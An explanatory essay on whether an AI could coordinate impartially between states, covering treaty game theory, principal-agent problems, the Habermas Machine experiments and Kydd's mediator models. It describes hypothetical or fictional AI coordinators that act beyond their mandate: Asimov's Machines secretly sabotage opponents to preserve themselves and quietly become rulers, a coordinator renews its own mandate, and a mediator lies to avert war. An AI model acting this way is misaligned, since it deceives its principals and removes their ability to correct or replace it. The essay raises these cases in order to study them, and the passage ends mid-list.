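# Could a central AI system act as an impartial global coordinator?

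## What a global coordinator would do, and what it means to have no agenda

A global coordinator is a person, institution or AI system that helps people, groups or states reach an arrangement that none of them could secure alone, or makes them keep to it. Diplomats, courts and international organisations do this work now. Some writers and governments propose giving part of it to artificial intelligence, usually arguing that a machine, unlike a human coordinator, has no nationality, career or family to favour. Whether that is a good reason depends on what the coordinator has to do and what "no agenda" means.

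### A race that neither side wants

In this example, two states, A and B, each decide whether to race ahead with a dangerous technology or hold back. The numbers are illustrative, and higher ones are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing, so A does better to race. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so A again does better to race. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of design ideas from the research organisation Forethought,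 uses similar reasoning to argue that without coordination, competition is likely to push AI companies to develop as fast as they can.

Talk alone does not help, because even if a trusted go-between convinces A that B will hold back, A still prefers the 4 it gets from racing to the 3 it gets from holding back. The third party has to change the payoffs. Suppose both states sign a treaty under which a coordinator takes 2 points from any state that races. Racing now yields 2 against a state that holds back and −1 against a state that races, while holding back still yields 3 and 0. Holding back is now better in both cases, and any penalty above 1 would do the same. The coordinator also has to detect racing. If it catches only one offender in four, a penalty of 2 is an expected loss of half a point, and both states go back to racing. Each state has good reason to sign the treaty, provided it binds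 neither until both have signed, because each gets 3 when both hold back and only 1 when both race.

Some conflicts need less intervention. If the payoff for racing against a state that holds back falls from 4 to 2, neither state wants to race when it expects the other to hold back. Fear can still drive both to race, because a state that holds back alone gets 0. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If both sides believe a go-between, it can prevent the race with a truthful message that raises each side's estimate from, say, 40% to 60%.

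A treaty also has to divide the gains between the states. Suppose it could give each state 3, or give A 4 and B 2, or the reverse. Each state would get only 1 from a race, so B might sign the treaty that gives it 2 if it sees no other offer. All three versions total 6, so they are equally efficient, and whoever drafts the treaty can choose among them. That choice gives B its strongest reason to ask whom the drafter works for.

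### Five roles, from least power to most

Article 33 of the UN Charter (United Nations, *Chapter VI*) requires states in a dangerous dispute to try peaceful means such as negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration or the courts. *Chapter 10 Key facts checklists* (Oxford University Press) distinguishes diplomatic means, such as mediation, from legal means, such as arbitration. A coordinator might one day govern as well as settle disputes, so the range of options has to extend beyond these means. A useful way to order them is by what happens when a party says no.

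A facilitator runs the conversation by gathering views, summarising them and pointing out where people already agree. Anyone who dislikes the summary can ignore it. A mediator carries information between the parties and proposes terms, but cannot impose them. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as assistance from a third party with the consent of those in the conflict, and lists consent and impartiality as separate fundamentals. An arbitrator issues a ruling that the parties have agreed in advance to accept. They can decline to enter arbitration, but once they have entered, they cannot reject an unfavourable ruling without breaking that agreement.

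A rule-setter or allocator decides for a whole class of cases, such as how much each fleet may fish or who gets water in a dry month. Its decisions affect people who never had a dispute and may never have agreed to anything. An enforcer makes parties comply through penalties or force, and it is a ruler if nobody can overrule or leave it.

Most of these jobs already exist at world level. *The Politics of Global Governance* (Frederking and Diehl, 2015) lists the functions of governance as defining standards, allocating resources, monitoring compliance, adjudicating disputes and enforcing rules, and finds all of them increasingly at work between states, though many separate bodies share them. *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) examines why states hand such work to standing organisations. Its answer, in Frederking and Diehl's summary, is that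 a central and independent body can do some things more efficiently, such as arbitrating disputes.

International relations scholars disagree about how much organisations can help states cooperate. Liberals hold that they help by supplying information, monitoring behaviour and punishing defectors, which is more or less what the coordinator did in the race between A and B. Realists reply that a state can always leave, and that organisations matter mainly as tools of the great powers. The realist point applies to an AI too, because better software might catch more cheats, but some state would still have to impose the penalty.

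### Three claims inside "no personal agenda"

People who say an AI has no agenda may mean that it treats the parties alike, that it is independent of whoever built it, or that it has no aims beyond its assigned task. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

Impartiality means giving no party's interests more weight because of who that party is. An impartial drafter would not give A the larger share of a treaty's benefits for being A, but it might do so because A has more people or gives up more by holding back. Impartiality doesn't settle how much these other reasons should count, so two impartial coordinators can reach different divisions.

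Independence means that nobody who built, owns or pays for the coordinator can steer it for their own benefit. If A's engineers programmed a calculator to count A's losses double, B would be right to refuse it, even though the calculator has no wishes.

To have no agenda, a coordinator must also have no aims beyond its task. One that split everything evenly between two states and took no instructions from its builder could still add a clause to every treaty renewing its own mandate. It would favour neither state, but it would have become a third party to their negotiations without their agreement.

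A coordinator must have some aim, or it would have no reason to propose anything. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), for example, works with all sides in wars to protect people caught up in the fighting, and the parties know this is its aim. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* describes how parties that distrust each other completely may still, over time, accept the ICRC as a neutral intermediary. The ICRC credits this to its long effort to explain its neutrality, keep confidences, avoid political alignment and give aid by need alone. Here, a personal agenda means an aim that steers the coordinator's choices and that the parties did not agree to.

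### How an agenda gets in

The most familiar source of an agenda is the builder's interests. A price-comparison website that earns commission from some insurers has a reason to list them near the top, even if every price is accurate. Institutions face the same pressure from whoever funds them. UN Today's *How do you define impartiality for international civil servants?* raises the question of whether it threatens impartiality that member states pay for most UN bodies. States had a similar worry when they experimented with international secretariats from the 1870s until the founding of the League of Nations. They kept adding safeguards for the secretariats' independence, because a go-between that favoured some members could make the existing mistrust worse.

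Training can also give a system preferences that nobody intended, because modern AI systems learn largely from patterns in examples. If a firm has mostly hired from two universities, a hiring filter that learns from its past decisions will tend to favour those two, though no one wrote such a rule. The filter's builder may be honest and unaware of this preference.

Aims can also arise from pursuing the task itself. Most long jobs go better if whoever does them stays in place, has money and suffers few interruptions. A charity founded to house homeless people soon needs a fundraising department, and before long it has firm opinions on how donations are taxed, even though its founders did not care about tax. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this worry about world institutions in a 2022 interview, transcribed in *The 6E Essay* (Velikovsky of Newcastle, 2023). He asked how anyone could set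 up a body that binds everybody and trust it not to "develop its own agenda", and gave bureaucrats as an example.

These sources need different remedies. Rules about ownership and funding can limit the builder's influence, but they don't remove a preference the system acquired in training, which someone has to find by testing. An aim that grows out of the task may be even harder to detect in advance, because it may appear only when the system has enough power to act on it.

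### Principals, legitimacy and accountability

Economists and political scientists use the term "principal-agent problem" for the difficulty of getting someone else to do your work as you would want it done. The principal is whoever the agent is supposed to act for. For example, someone selling a house wants the best price, but an estate agent on 1.5% commission earns only 150 from an extra 10,000 on the sale and may prefer to close this week. The agent also knows the market better, so the seller cannot easily tell whose interests the agent's advice serves. Tying pay to results, inspecting the work and finding another agent each help a little. Many accounts of international organisations apply the same idea, assuming that staff will seek more resources and authority against the member states' interests.

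A coordinator makes the problem harder in two ways. It has several principals who disagree, so serving one faithfully may mean betraying another. Dismissal, the usual last resort, also works badly. If A could dismiss the coordinator as soon as it caught A racing, the penalty would deter nobody. A coordinator that enforces anything has to be hard for one party to remove but possible for the parties to remove together, and designing for both is difficult.

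An AI has no salary to increase and no wish to work less, which removes some familiar causes of the principal-agent problem. But the problem still arises whenever an agent pursues something slightly different from what its principals want and they cannot see the difference. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the match between what a system pursues and what its principals want it to pursue.

Even a coordinator that served everyone perfectly might lack legitimacy, which is the right to make decisions that bind others. A stranger might divide an inheritance more sensibly than the probate court, but the heirs could still reject the stranger's decision. Legitimacy also has practical effects among states. Frederking and Diehl count it among the reasons the United Nations survived where the League of Nations failed: governments felt obliged to justify themselves before the UN even when they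 were acting against its principles. The United States took its case there during the Cuban Missile Crisis and before invading Iraq.

Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can reverse them and impose consequences, so publishing explanations is not enough. A ruler can be legitimate without being accountable, like a hereditary king whose subjects accept his right to rule although he answers to no one. A debt collector may be strictly accountable to the creditor, but the debtors never gave either of them any authority. Any proposed coordinator therefore raises four questions: whose objective it serves, where an agenda could enter, who can check it, and who can replace it.

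### Asimov's Machines and the proposals since

Isaac Asimov worked through most of these difficulties in his science-fiction story "The Evitable Conflict" (*I, Robot*, 1950). In 2052 four supercomputers, the Machines, each run the economy of one region of the Earth. They obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. War, famine and unemployment have ended, but small faults start to appear: World Steel makes twenty thousand tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a mercury mine in Spain under-produces. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, asks for an inspection and learns that no human could carry one out, because the Machines were not designed directly by people. A team of mathematicians worked out one artificial brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, and reached the Machines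 after ten such steps. When Byerley asks the Machine itself about the steel figures, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who dislike taking orders from the Machines. He thinks its members are ignoring instructions to discredit the system, and he plans to outlaw the Society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, argues instead that because the Machines work for everyone, their law now forbids harm to *humanity*. In her view, economic disruption harms humanity most, and its most likely future cause is the destruction of the Machines. They therefore protect themselves, "for us", by arranging small failures that remove the Society's members from their positions. Executives can't prevent this by disobeying, because a Machine treats their habit of disobedience as data and adjusts its next answer to allow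 for it.

Calvin says earlier in the story that the Machines "lack personality", and nothing in the story suggests that they serve an owner. They still acquire an agenda, entirely from their task. Byerley points out that a Machine cannot enforce its instructions, so formally it only allocates resources and people choose to comply. But its control of the whole economy gradually makes it a ruler, though nobody has changed its job.

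When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always subject to climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. That does not really meet his objection, because nobody chooses a drought's victims or hides the reasons for it. She adds that only the Machines know what the ultimate good of humanity requires. But the possibilities she lists include a pastoral society, complete urbanisation, a caste system and anarchy, and the rule against harming humanity does not by itself determine which is best. The Machines make that choice without telling anyone. The story is fiction, and Calvin admits that her theory is a guess, so it is no evidence of how real systems behave, but it does expose a gap in the argument that a machine without a personality must have no agenda.

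Later writers imagined coordination at very different scales. In 2014 Bostrom described the singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which might be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI. In 2023 Velikovsky of Newcastle, an amateur enthusiast for the idea, proposed that people play and criticise simple games about a "global governor" so that its designers could learn what humanity values. Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 are more modest. Forethought sketches AI facilitators, mediators, arbitrators and monitors for particular groups and deals, ranks them roughly by how achievable they are with present technology, and puts facilitation first. It warns that the same tools could help price-fixers and coup plotters, and concedes that the full version of AI arbitration would need a degree of fairness and neutrality that nobody can yet achieve. Deseret News (2026)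 retold Asimov's story in March, taking the view that computers do not run its readers' economy but that the economy could no longer run without them.

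## The Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts common ground

Facilitation gives a coordinator less power than any of the other roles, and researchers have already tested an AI facilitator with thousands of people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe a Google DeepMind system that reads the private opinions of a small group and drafts a statement the whole group might endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, as they read him, thought rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. They call it a mediator because it consults each person separately and then proposes a text. Unlike an AI that allocates resources, it doesn't decide who gets what.

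### From five opinions to one statement

A group of up to five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The machine then processes these opinions using two language models (programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text). The first model writes 16 candidate statements for the group. The second uses each person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate, which gives a predicted ranking of the 16 candidates for each member.

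The second model was trained on earlier participants' rankings to score each statement for each person, so that the gap between two scores predicts which statement the person will prefer. If statement X scores *x* and statement Y scores *y*, the predicted chance that the person prefers X is 1/(1 + e^(*y* − *x*)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%.

The system then combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidate statements in pairs. The designers chose it partly because near-identical statements do not split the vote. Suppose three members hold one view and two hold another, and the candidates include three near-copies of the majority's statement. If everyone voted for a single favourite, the copies might get one vote each and the minority's statement would win with two. In pairwise comparisons, each copy beats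 the minority's statement by three to two.

This simulated election takes seconds. The machine runs it several times to produce a handful of statements, which the people themselves then rate and rank. The same rule picks a winner, and each person writes a private critique of it. The machine drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner. The group ranks these too, and then each member chooses between the first winner and the revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes.

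### The results

In all, 5,734 UK adults took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

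That is a modest lead over amateurs, and it comes from first drafts, because this comparison had no round of critiques. A professional mediator would normally go back to the parties several times. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the amateurs' 105. Length affected the ratings, but the machine still led on endorsement after the researchers adjusted for it.

The critiques made a clearer difference. In three further sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. People might like a text more just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but some of the new statements did not use them. Participants still ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that did not.

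The discussions also left groups less divided. The researchers measured the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, and it grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides can move the gap from 20 points (a 3–2 split) to 60 (a 4–1 split), so the average effect is roughly one person changing sides in every five discussions. The gap did not change when 372 other people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement.

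The shared statement seems to matter, but an AI may not need to write it. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. They suggest that consulting people separately and then proposing a common text may cause the convergence. If so, the AI's main advantages are speed and lower cost.

The team repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Groups again became less divided. On some questions, opinion also moved in the same direction across separate groups. Support for making asylum policy more open rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

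When many groups use the same machine and their views shift in the same direction, the machine is an obvious possible cause. The researchers tested whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, but they measured only which side a statement leaned towards. Their test could miss a system that leaned neither way but still presented one side's arguments more persuasively.

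### Do dissenters get a fair hearing?

Tessler and colleagues claim that successful statements included dissenting voices while respecting the majority. To test this, they used software to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how far the minority's opinions pulled the group statement towards them. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. Dissenters' critiques raised that weight to 0.36 in the revised statements. If the majority stands at +1 and the minority at −1, the text moved from 0.42 to 0.28, closer to the minority.

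The researchers asked 155 outside raters to judge the machine's statements and those written by human mediators. The raters found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. The paper's one-page summary nevertheless says the machine's statements were rated higher for "perceived fairness". The nearest support for this in the raters' answers is that the machine's statements seemed less likely to contain the writer's own opinion.

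These findings can both be true, because the machine may give dissenters their proportional share without doing better than an amateur trying to be fair. The human comparison also left out the critiques, so it did not test the stage at which the machine gave minorities the most weight. People's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Of the discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

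### When majorities run in a circle

Even perfect predictions of what everyone wants would not always identify one statement as the group's choice. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are considering three draft statements on the voting age: *Lower* (16 for all elections), *Local* (16 for local elections only) and *Keep* (18 for everything). Cara prefers *Keep* and likes *Local* least, because it would create two different voting ages.

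| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Lower | Local | Keep |
| **Ben** | Local | Keep | Lower |
| **Cara** | Keep | Lower | Local |

Ann and Cara prefer *Lower* to *Local*, Ann and Ben prefer *Local* to *Keep*, and Ben and Cara prefer *Keep* to *Lower*. Whichever statement the machine returns, two of the three people prefer the same alternative. The Schulze method produces a three-way tie here, so a coin toss or some further rule has to pick the winner.

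In larger groups, the Schulze method can break such a circle. Suppose four more people join, two who agree with Ann, one with Ben and one with Cara. *Lower* now beats *Local* by 5–2, *Local* beats *Keep* by 5–2, and *Keep* beats *Lower* by 4–3. The method compares chains of wins by the narrowest win in each. The chain from *Lower* through *Local* to *Keep* contains only 5–2 wins, which outweigh the single 4–3 win in the other direction, so *Lower* comes first. Yet a majority prefers *Keep* to *Lower*, so *Keep* would have won if nobody had drafted *Local*.

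The economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof in 1951 that this kind of trouble has no general cure. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for the group, whatever the individual rankings happen to be. A reasonable person might ask such a rule to meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders those two, and not on what they think of Z.
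- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all three. The Schulze method does not meet the second, which is why the presence of *Local* could determine whether *Lower* or *Keep* ranked higher.

Someone therefore has to choose which condition a would-be neutral summariser will sacrifice, and the parties may have different interests in that choice. Whoever writes the list of candidates also gains influence. In the Habermas Machine, the first language model writes that list, and the published procedure does not require its 16 drafts to cover the range of views in the group.

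The theorem does not make every summary arbitrary. If Cara had ranked *Local* second, it would have beaten both rivals. When opinions lie along a single scale and everyone prefers statements closer to their own position, a middle statement usually wins. A good drafter may also find a fourth statement that all three people like better, which is probably the best argument for giving the job to a system that can write many drafts quickly. When no such statement exists, majority preference alone can't choose among the three original statements.

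### Where an agenda could enter

The designers trained the machine to maximise the group's approval, but a statement everyone approves of may not help the group decide well. "The voting age deserves careful thought" might please Ann, Ben and Cara equally without settling anything. The outside raters judged the machine's statements more informative than the humans', which suggests that vagueness was not a serious problem in groups of five. However, the machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement.

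Somebody also has to choose the questions. The team wrote 175 examples, used a language model to generate 10,000 questions from them, and kept about 5,500 after removing any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments or failed other checks. Palomo Hernández objected in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that this leaves the political agenda to an AI and its designers. One of the team's examples asked about "further" increases in corporation tax, a word that can suggest taxes have already gone up a lot. He also complains that the list included horoscopes but not the regulation of big technology companies. As he concedes, the machine would work just as well on questions that participants chose themselves, so a different organiser could fix this.

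Problems with the training data are harder to fix. The second model learned people's preferences from UK residents, so its predictions may be less accurate for people who think or write differently. An inaccurate prediction has the same effect as a miscounted vote, and the person affected never sees it. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), which reports tests of language models as mediators among people based in America, warns that such models may be too Western in outlook and could make disputes between cultures worse. This risk is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use such a model to mediate between states.

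Palomo Hernández suggests that Google, which owns the machine, benefits from publicising a wholesome use of AI, because people who see less risk in the technology will demand less regulation. He has no evidence that this interest influenced any statement the machine wrote. Still, a group discussing how to regulate Google would have good reason to want another mediator. The Habermas Machine paper declares no competing interests, although all its authors list Google DeepMind among their affiliations. They published their questions and the human feedback they used for training, so outsiders can at least check that part of the system for bias.

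Participants can check a statement more directly, by criticising it or ranking it last. But they can't easily judge whether it treats the other participants fairly, because in the main experiments they did not read each other's opinions.

### Approval and reasoned agreement

Deliberative democrats think that collective decisions become legitimate through public argument among free and equal citizens. For them, it matters how people came to approve of a statement, not only whether they all do. Palomo Hernández points out that users of the Habermas Machine write and vote alone, without having to answer one another. If they change their minds, they do so after reading a text that an algorithm selected for its likely appeal, and he does not regard this as deliberation at all. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of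 agreement a consensus generator produces.

This is a practical concern for treaties as well as a philosophical one. Two governments can approve the same ambiguous clause for opposite reasons and may discover this only when one accuses the other of breaking it.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They say a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement" without sharing every view in it. They also recommend using the machine within a larger process, with a balanced group of participants. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that a different prompt could make the machine highlight disagreement instead of consensus. That option is useful, but it also shows how much depends on whoever writes the prompt.

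Palomo Hernández goes further and argues that the machine counts as a failure unless it produces agreement, whereas Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and wanted every outcome to stay open to challenge. The experiments don't really support the first claim. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, so about six in ten discussions still ended with people on different sides, yet the procedure worked. His point about argument is harder to answer, because participants' reasons reach the machine, and some reach the final text, but nobody has to defend a reason against someone who rejects it.

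The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes the writer Alex Ross as reporting that Google did not have the philosopher Habermas's permission to use his name and that Habermas was "horrified" when he heard of the scheme.

### Work since 2024

When Palomo Hernández wrote in 2025, only the design team had tested the machine, and the public could not use it. Later research has mostly explored other ways of using AI in group discussion, and some of it is directly relevant to the original machine's weaknesses.

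One approach uses AI only to prepare people for a discussion they then hold among themselves. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to different kinds of preparation. Some first talked to a chatbot that helped them organise their thoughts without steering them towards a view. Their discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a standard index of deliberative quality than those of people who had not reflected beforehand. The gain was nearly as large compared with people who had reflected without help, and the benefit was largest in groups that disagreed. The effect is small to moderate, but it suggests that an AI can help a group deliberate without writing its conclusion.

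Other systems avoid picking a single statement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes two of them. Pol.is, an online platform, asks participants to vote on one another's statements and groups people by their answers to map where they disagree. Fish and colleagues choose a set of statements that represents the participants' opinions proportionally. With Ann, Ben and Cara, either method could report all three positions and leave the decision to them. This avoids a false consensus, but it doesn't help a group that has to sign one text.

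Scale is a further problem. Tessler and colleagues expect their method to work in theory for hundreds of people at once, but they tested it only in groups of up to five. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which several language models each summarised 1,000 opinions on two questions. Every model represented the opinions of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else's. The models did not use the Habermas Machine's simulated vote or round of critiques, so the machine might do better. But it is far from clear that one dissenter among a thousand could change the text by writing a critique, as one among five can.

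Deliberating in a large group also takes a lot of effort, because members have to read drafts, write comments and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* proposes delegating this work to AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. In the 2024 experiments, the machine predicted what people would prefer and then those people voted, so they could overrule a bad prediction. If the representatives also vote, a mistake about what someone wants could reach the final statement unless that person checks.

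## The mediator who wants only peace, a model from international relations

People who used the Habermas Machine had little reason to lie to it or doubt it, but states on the edge of war have good reason to do both. A mediator often has to give one side unwelcome news, usually that the other side will fight unless it gets a concession. The news helps only if the listener believes it. Many diplomats think having no stake in the outcome makes a mediator credible. Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina in 1982, wrote that an honest broker "must, above all, be neutral".

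In *Which Side Are You On*, Kydd (2003) quotes Haig and uses game theory to argue that he was wrong. In Kydd's model, the parties have no reason to believe a mediator who cares only about avoiding war. This is a problem for any coordinator, human or artificial, whose main appeal is that it has nothing to gain.

### A warning that nobody believes

An example with illustrative numbers shows how the model works. State A is about to make a demand of its rival, B, and puts the probability that B is tough rather than weak at 0.4. B will accept a soft demand, which is worth 50 to A. A hard demand is worth 80 to A if B accepts it and 30 if B goes to war. A tough B always goes to war over a hard demand, while a weak B does so with probability 0.1.

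If A knows nothing more, a hard demand leads to war with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. A's expected payoff from a hard demand is 0.54 × 80 + 0.46 × 30 = 57, more than the 50 from a soft demand, so A makes the hard demand.

Now suppose a mediator knows which kind of rival B is, and A believes what the mediator says. If the mediator says "tough", a hard demand would certainly lead to war and give A only 30, so A makes a soft demand. If the mediator says "weak", A makes a hard demand because its expected payoff is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75. With an honest mediator, war happens only when B is weak and fights anyway, which has probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. A's expected payoff rises to 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 75 = 65.

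But suppose the mediator wants only to prevent war and discovers that B is weak. If it tells the truth, A will demand hard, with a 10% risk of war. If it says "tough" instead, A will demand softly and there will be no war. So the mediator says "tough", as it would if B really were tough. A can work this out, so it ignores the warning even when it is true and demands hard, and the risk of war goes back to 46%.

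A mediator who cares about A's share can have a reason to be honest. Suppose it counts each point A gains as one point for itself and counts a war as an additional loss of *L*. When B is weak, telling the truth gains A 25 points on average (75 instead of 50) but adds a 10% risk of war, so the mediator is honest if *L* is below 250 (0.1*L* is less than 25). When B is tough, telling the truth both helps A and prevents a war, so the mediator has no reason to lie. A mediator who gives A's points no weight lies whenever B is weak, even if it minds war only slightly.

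In Kydd's full model, the mediator's information can be wrong, and a mediator can also be too biased. A mediator who hated concessions even more than A did would hide evidence that B was tough. A can believe a mediator whose bias is neither too weak nor too strong, because A knows the mediator would have told it if a concession were unnecessary.

Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig admitted that he sympathized with the British. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia. Russia sympathized with Serbia, so Slobodan Milosevic had reason to listen when Russians told him to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously.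 He accepted NATO's terms.

These cases fit the theory but don't test its most surprising part, because neither mediator wanted only peace. Haig was biased against the side he was warning, and even people who believe in neutral mediators would expect that to cause trouble. Kydd also cites a counterargument that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims by then and that the invasion threat was not important.

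Even so, a mediator can have an agenda without favouring either state or taking orders from anyone, because wanting only peace is itself an aim. State A also wants good terms, and would accept a 10% risk of war to get 80 instead of 50, a risk the mediator would not take. One may well think the mediator has the better values here. But if A asked for information and the mediator tells it whatever will make it back down, the mediator is pursuing an aim that A did not agree to, and A has good reason to stop listening.

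### Which aims suit which message

Bias is not always an advantage. In the milder version of the arms race described earlier, a mediator could prevent the race by reassuring both states, but only if they believed the mediator. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005), a working version of an article Kydd published in 2006, examines when they would do so.

Here the mediator knows something about how trustworthy each side is and can vouch for one to the other. Each side gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A trustworthy state gets at most 1 by betraying a cooperating partner, and an untrustworthy one gets more. A mediator who wants only cooperation vouches for every state, trustworthy or not, so again neither side learns anything from its assurances. A mediator biased towards A fails as well, because it would tell B that A is trustworthy even if A planned to cheat.

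In a single encounter, both sides can believe a mediator only if it would rather see no deal than see either side cheated. Kydd calls such a mediator "exploitation averse". A mediator may have this preference because it wants a moderate settlement that gives something to each side, as long as it does not fear war so much that it would say anything to prevent one. Over repeated encounters, the prospect of future work can keep a mediator with a limited bias honest, if states stop hiring mediators that have vouched for a cheat. Kydd concludes that unbiased mediators are the best at building trust, which is nearly the reverse of his result about warnings.

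Researchers disagree partly because they define bias differently. Robert Rauchhaus found in a similar model that neutral mediators can be credible about a state's resolve. As Kydd explains, Rauchhaus calls a mediator neutral if its favourite settlement lies between the two on offer, whereas Kydd's unbiased mediator does not care which settlement the parties choose. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam found that biased mediators are not credible about military power, but the biased mediators in their model do not mind war. In all three models, a mediator who wants only peace is ineffective.

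Outside scrutiny may also keep a mediator honest. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model and argue that democratic states have more to lose by deceiving the parties, because their media are more likely to find out. The mediator's aims matter less if others can catch it lying.

### Where the mediator gets its information

In the example, the mediator simply knew whether B was tough. A real mediator may have to ask B, and a weak B would like A to think it is tough, because A would then make a soft demand. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute*, consider both whether B will tell the mediator the truth and whether A will believe the mediator. B has a reason to lie if A will believe the mediator, and if A won't, B can safely tell the truth but the mediator can't convince A of it.

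Fey and Ramsay prove that two sides talking directly can achieve anything they could achieve through such a mediator. The result holds for any procedure for the talks, whether or not the mediator is biased. The proof assumes that states can refuse a settlement, that their secrets concern matters such as resolve or the cost of fighting, and that the mediator knows only what they tell it.

A mediator can do most about the last condition. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990, the American official Robert Gates brought both governments evidence from US intelligence and war games about what a war would do to them, so he could offer more than messages from the other side. Fey and Ramsay's result suggests that parties choosing a mediator should ask what it can find out for itself, as well as whom it favours.

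### A fixed rule in place of the right aims

The mediator who wants only peace would be better off if it could not lie. The risk of war would then be 6%, compared with 46% when A ignores the mediator. The problem is that the mediator chooses its message after learning what B is like. If it could commit beforehand to a rule that A knows and trusts, A could rely on that rule without having to consider what the mediator wants.

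A would also follow a mediator that sometimes gives false warnings. A hard demand is worth 30 to A against a tough rival and 75 against a weak one. If *t* is the chance that B is tough, A's expected payoff from demanding hard is 75 − 45*t*, which falls to 50 when *t* is 5/9. The mediator can therefore give some false warnings, as long as at least five in every nine warnings are true. It does this by calling every tough rival and 8 in every 15 weak ones "tough".

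| What the mediator does | Risk of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, or always says "tough" | 46% | 57 |
| Follows a rule of always telling the truth | 6% | 65 |
| Follows the rule with some false warnings | 2.8% | 57 |

The third rule is best for peace, but it leaves A no better off than with no mediator. The rule also doesn't have to be secret, because A would follow it even knowing exactly how often the mediator lies. Once at work, a mediator committed to a rule can therefore do without the right aims, but someone still has to choose the rule, and their agenda can influence that choice.

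*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that commitment can help a mediator whose only information comes from the parties. Fey and Ramsay's result does not apply to the paper's model because each state has private information about who would win a war, and this affects what the other state could expect from fighting.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. Two equally strong states would each expect 40 from fighting. If a strong state fought a weak one, the strong state would expect 60 and the weak one 20. Each state is strong with probability 0.4 and knows only its own strength. A strong state therefore expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 from war, so it would refuse an even split of 50 each.

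With these numbers, Hörner and colleagues' formulas give the following rule. The mediator asks each state in private how strong it is, keeps the answers secret, and then acts on them:

- If both say they are weak, it proposes 50–50.
- If only one says it is strong, it proposes 60–40 in that state's favour three times in four, and 50–50 otherwise.
- If both say they are strong, it proposes 50–50 three times in eight. Otherwise it walks out, and they fight.

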